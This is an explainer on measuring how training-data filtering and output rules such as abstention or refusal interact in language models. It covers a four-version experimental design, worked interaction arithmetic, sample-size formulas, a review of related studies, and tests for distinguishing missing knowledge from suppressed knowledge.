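The filter also makes mistakes. When the researchers tested the software on accurate captions written by people, it confirmed only 72% of the objects in a very detailed collection and 79% in a simpler one. The software tends to miss distant or partly hidden objects, so the filter can reject a caption that correctly mentions them. The filter also checks objects and their attributes but not what the objects are doing, so a caption about a dog chasing a cat can pass even if the cat is chasing the dog.

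## Testing a filter and a rule together

Developers who filter training data usually add output rules as well, and each can change the effect of the other. A filtered model may guess when asked about the removed subject, so a rule requiring it to admit ignorance could prevent more false answers than it would in an unfiltered model. The rule could also work less well, because a model trained on little text about a subject may not recognise questions about it. Developers can't tell which happens by testing the filter and the rule separately.

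### Four versions of one model

The test needs a version of the model with neither measure, one with only the filter, one with only the rule and one with both. If the rule is a written instruction or a piece of software, the developer can train just two models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and switch the rule on and off for each. If the rule has to be trained in, the developer gives both models the same fine-tuning.

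Everything else should stay the same, including the instructions, the generation settings and the grader. A filtered corpus is smaller, so one pass over it gives a model less training. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass, to match the unfiltered model's token count. They have released these models, so a developer who can't afford pretraining can start from them, but would first need to give them all the same training in conversation.

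The developer tests all four versions on the same three sets of questions and reports the results for each set separately. The first set covers the removed subject, the second covers nearby subjects, which the filter or the rule may affect by mistake, and the third covers unrelated subjects, to detect any general damage. Nearby subjects can be hard to separate from the removed one. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology as nearby subjects but left out virology and medical genomics because they overlapped too much with the removed material.

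### A worked example

Suppose the four versions of an invented model give these results per 100 questions on the removed subject:

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65 | 30 | 5 |
| Filter only | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| Rule only | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 8 | 25 | 67 |

The rule prevents 10 wrong answers in the unfiltered model and 45 in the filtered one. The interaction is the difference between these two changes:

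(25 − 70) − (20 − 30) = −45 + 10 = −35

The rule prevents 35 more wrong answers per 100 questions when the filter is present than when it is absent. The filter's effect changes by the same amount, since it adds 40 wrong answers without the rule but only 5 with it. If the two effects had added up, the version with both would have given 30 + 40 − 10 = 60 wrong answers instead of 25.

For correct answers, the interaction is (8 − 10) − (60 − 65) = +3. The rule removes five correct answers from the unfiltered model but only two from the filtered model, because the filtered model gives only 10 correct answers without the rule.

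Part of an interaction can arise because the filtered model makes more mistakes for the rule to prevent. A rule that halved wrong answers in every model would lower them from 30 to 15 in the unfiltered model and from 70 to 35 in the filtered one, an interaction of −20 despite the equal proportional effect. In the example, the rule removes a third of the unfiltered model's wrong answers and almost two-thirds of the filtered model's, so it is more effective on the filtered model in both absolute and proportional terms.

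The hallucination rate would again be misleading, because the filter alone lowers it from 86% to 78% even though the number of wrong answers more than doubles.

### How the cost of an error changes the choice

Suppose each correct answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts L points. The version with neither measure scores 65 − 30L, and the version with only the rule scores 60 − 20L. The version with neither measure scores higher when L is below 0.5, and the rule-only version scores higher when L is above 0.5. When L is above 3, both scores are negative, and a service that declined every question on the subject would do better.

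The version with both the filter and the rule is never the best choice on this scale, because the rule alone gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. The large interaction means only that the rule offsets most of the damage the filter does.

This changes if correct answers are dangerous, as with instructions for making a weapon. If a correct answer does H units of harm and a wrong one does L units, the version with both the filter and the rule does 8H + 25L of harm, while the rule alone does 60H + 20L. Using both is better if H is more than about a tenth of L. Declining every question would do no harm, but a block that broad would probably also stop harmless questions on nearby subjects, and anyone who can download the model could remove it.

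The results for the other two sets of questions may matter more than the interaction. If 2% of users' questions concern the removed subject, an interaction of 35 wrong answers per 100 is only 0.7 per 100 overall. A filter that caused one extra wrong answer per 100 on all other subjects would cancel that out.

### How many questions to ask

A small difference between two versions can be due to chance. If each version gets its own random sample of questions, the number needed per version is approximately

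n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of wrong answers. The constant 7.85 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. To tell 20% from 25%, the developer needs 7.85 × 0.3475/0.0025, or about 1,090 questions per version. To tell 20% from 30%, about 290 are enough.

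Giving both versions the same questions usually reduces the number of questions needed, because hard questions are then hard for both. A paired test, such as McNemar's test, uses only the questions on which the result changed. Suppose 7.5% of the questions go from not wrong to wrong, and 2.5% go the other way. The difference is still 5 percentage points, but about 310 questions are enough to detect it.

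*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) reports paired results for a model asked 400 questions about things it didn't know, with and without artificial activation of an internal feature associated with unknown names. Activating the feature turned 197 answers into abstentions and 13 abstentions into answers. Total abstentions rose from 132 to 316, a net increase of 46 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40.5 to 51.5). An unpaired calculation from the same totals gives an interval of about 40 to 52. Pairing narrowed the interval only slightly because more than half of the responses changed.

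In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.5 to check its draft replies to customers for unsupported claims and broken rules. In three runs on 500 conversations, the share of text answers with hallucinations fell from 17.5% to 15.8%. The paired confidence interval for the reduction was 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

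Detecting an interaction takes more data than the simple comparison because an interaction combines the random errors of four results instead of two. With rates between 20% and 25%, detecting an interaction of 5 points takes about 2,180 separate questions per version, or about 8,700 in total, compared with 2,180 in total for the simple comparison. An interaction half as large would take four times as many questions. The interaction of 35 points in the example would take only about 50 per version.

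Pairing can also reduce these numbers. For each question, the developer scores a wrong answer as 1 and any other response as 0, then calculates (both − filter only) − (rule only − neither). The average over all questions is the interaction, and the variation between questions gives its margin of error.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses the four-version design to test two output rules: an instruction to abstain and a structural gate that enforces abstention. One of its tests has 50 questions for each of three models. That is enough to detect a very large interaction in a single model, but probably not a 10-point interaction.

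Several rewordings of one question provide less information than the same number of separate questions, so the analysis should treat them as a group. Two training runs with the same data can produce somewhat different models, and adding questions to the test doesn't remove this variation. A developer who trains each version only once may mistake it for an effect of the filter.

### Studies that changed both data and rules

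Six searches of arXiv, a public archive of research papers, found no study that scored all four versions for false answers. The searches did not cover journals, news or company websites. The closest example that covers all four versions measures toxic language.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion parameters on clean web text, with or without added posts from the forum 4chan. The model trained on clean text alone corresponds to the filtered version. They tested each model with and without an instruction to keep its output respectful and free of toxic content. An automatic tool rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

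| Training data | First test, no instruction | First test, instruction | Second test, no instruction | Second test, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 29.1 | 46.1 | 24.8 |
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 32.1 | 31.2 | 31.0 |

Without the instruction, the clean model was less toxic than the model trained on 4chan, but adding the instruction reversed the order on both tests. The interactions are about +11 and +21, so the rule was much less effective after filtering, the opposite of the invented example. Li and colleagues found that toxic text was easier to identify from the internal activity of the model trained on 4chan, which may have made toxicity easier to suppress.

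The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers kept the amount of clean text constant, so the 4chan model had more training text in total. They chose the 10% share because it had given the best results with another method of reducing toxicity, and larger shares sometimes worked less well.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) also suggests that filtering alone can backfire. It reports how often models complied with harmful requests after safety training and a further round of training on maths. The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on raw text and 43.8% for one pretrained on only the safest text. Adding rewritten versions of unsafe documents to the safest text lowered the rate to 33.6%, and then adding examples of refusals as well lowered it to 25.1%. No version adds the refusals to raw text, so these figures don't show whether the effect of the refusals depends on the filtering.

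For factual subjects, filtering may instead make an output rule work better. Rathi and Radford found that refusal training worked better after token removal than without a filter. They argue that toxic text mostly uses ordinary words in a toxic context, so a model needs experience of it to recognise it, while a removed subject has its own vocabulary. It remains unproven that combining the two methods reduces false answers.

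Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, found another way training data can weaken a rule. They created biographies of invented people and varied how strongly a surname predicted details such as birthplace. They then trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As surnames became more predictive, the models gave this answer less often for unfamiliar people. They also answered fewer questions correctly about people they had been trained on, mostly because they said "I don't know" instead. A filter could have a similar effect if it mainly removed exceptions to such a pattern, though the study did not test filtering.

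Differences in training data may also have no visible effect until a later stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made copies of a partly trained model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining. After the same fine-tuning, the copy that ended on safety texts and the copy that ended on web pages refused harmful requests about equally often. After both then had the same training on pairs of better and worse responses, the web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0, an interaction of 8.2 points. The results were similar in all three repetitions. Lu and colleagues did not measure false answers, but their result is a good reason to repeat the four-version test after every later stage of training.

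The customer-support study by Stoianov and colleagues measures hallucination but doesn't test all four combinations of filter and rule. Filtering the fine-tuning examples reduced hallucinations but also made the agent answer fewer requests. Their judge also counted a broken response rule as a hallucination, even if the answer was true. For example, it counted telling invited customers about the bonus for the person who invited them. In a test of an output rule, this would combine broken rules with false statements, so a developer should count the two separately.

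### Missing or suppressed knowledge

When a model declines to answer, the knowledge may be missing or a rule may be suppressing it. A developer who has all four versions can start with the one that has only the filter. In the invented example, the version with both the filter and the rule declines 67 questions, but the version with only the filter answers just 10 correctly, so the model probably lacks the knowledge to answer most of the 67. Someone who has only the finished model needs other tests.

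One way to test whether a model has knowledge that an output rule may be suppressing is to ask the same question many times, with varied wording. If the correct answer appears more often than guessing would explain, the model has some of the knowledge. Researchers used this method to find that Chinese models knew facts about which they often made false statements. The absence of correct answers is weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. If 100 attempts produce no correct answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and an effective rule could push it far lower than that without removing the knowledge.

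A consistent answer isn't proof of knowledge either. Wang, Dong and colleagues asked models each question ten times and found that answers closely associated with words in the question were more consistent, even when they were wrong. When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model named the Association for Computing Machinery, which often appears alongside "computer scientist", instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Tests that use repeated sampling therefore need questions with known answers.

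Another test compares recall with recognition. The developer first asks an open question, then offers the correct answer among several options. A model that can't produce the answer but reliably picks it out has at least part of the knowledge. Unrestricted models also tend to do better at recognition than recall, so the developer should compare the gap with that of a version with neither the filter nor the rule. A model can also sometimes infer the correct answer from the options. Scoring each answer separately, as O'Brien and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but a trained-in rule may still lower the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

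A further problem is that some abstentions are a response to the added "unknown" option itself. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), researchers replaced this option with random words in logic problems. Models still chose one of these words, "Triangular", in more than 30% of cases on one set of problems and in 14% to 21% on another. Repeating a test with a meaningless option gives an estimate of how many abstentions the extra option causes.

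The developer can also supply a passage that contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues did this with models fine-tuned with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on an unwanted subject. These models often failed to use the passage, unlike models trained on filtered data. Such a failure suggests suppression if the model can use similar passages on other subjects. Answering correctly from the passage is weaker evidence against suppression, because some rules allow a model to answer from documents but not from memory.

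The best comparison is with an otherwise identical model that never trained on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models and circuit-broken models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the removed biology. The filtered models' scores didn't change, but the circuit-broken models quickly regained their biological knowledge, so it must have been suppressed.

Training a model on the subject can also help show whether its knowledge was suppressed or never learned, because suppressed knowledge should return faster than a model can learn it for the first time. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text their largest models needed to match the unfiltered one. A model that had undergone unlearning needed about a thirteenth as much text as one trained without medical words, but two-thirds as much as one trained on filtered documents. The difference is therefore much clearer when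 the comparison model's training data was filtered thoroughly.

These comparisons require access to the model's parameters and a matching model, which outsiders rarely have for commercial products. A model trained without the subject may also answer some questions correctly by chance or have learned some facts from documents the filter missed. The tests are better for estimating how much knowledge of a subject is missing than for determining whether any single fact is missing.

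### Looking for unexpected side effects

Even three sets of questions cover only the effects the developer thought to test. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for other differences between a model and a changed version of it.

The search first groups related prompts and collects responses to them from both models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and writes a hypothesis about how the models differ. A judge model then reads new responses, not labeled by model, and uses the hypothesis to score which model each response resembles more. The hypothesis passes if the scores separate the two models better than chance would explain. Because some hypotheses would pass by luck, a statistical correction is meant to keep false findings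 to about 5% of those that pass.

To check the method, Pope and colleagues gave one copy of a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. They ran the search four times for each persona, using prompts about other personality traits. In every run, at least one hypothesis that passed identified the hidden persona. On average, 65% of the prompt groups led to such a hypothesis.

They then compared Llama 2 7B with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. These are the averages of three runs:

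| Prompts | Hypotheses tested | Hypotheses that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 0 |
| Unfinished texts about people and other subjects (BOLD) | 50 | 10 |
| Questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 15 | 0.67 |

On the unfinished texts, the changed model more often left blanks, became vague or made false statements, such as giving people the wrong roles, so the unlearning had affected factual statements about subjects other than Harry Potter. The effect was mild. Even the best hypothesis separated the models with a score of only 0.644, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who had used only TruthfulQA would probably have missed the effect.

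After researchers edited ten facts in another model, the search found that the edited model often described entertainers as politicians with links to the Soviet Union or Albania. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the Albanian capital. A standard test of the model's yes-or-no answers showed almost no change.

The method finds only differences that the chosen prompts bring out, and it can miss rare failures. The zero for personality and values therefore doesn't prove that unlearning had no effect on them. A hypothesis often combines several differences, and it can pass even if part of it is wrong, because the judge needs only some of them to tell the models apart. The search also doesn't measure how often a false statement occurs.

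The method costs about nine cents per hypothesis, so a developer can afford to run it on several pairs of versions. The developer could compare the filtered model with and without the rule, then do the same for the unfiltered model. If a difference appears in only one comparison, the filter and the rule may interact, or the search may have missed the difference in the other comparison. To find out, the developer can turn the hypothesis into questions with known answers and count each version's wrong answers. For a hypothesis about people's occupations, for example, all four versions would answer the same questions about occupations.
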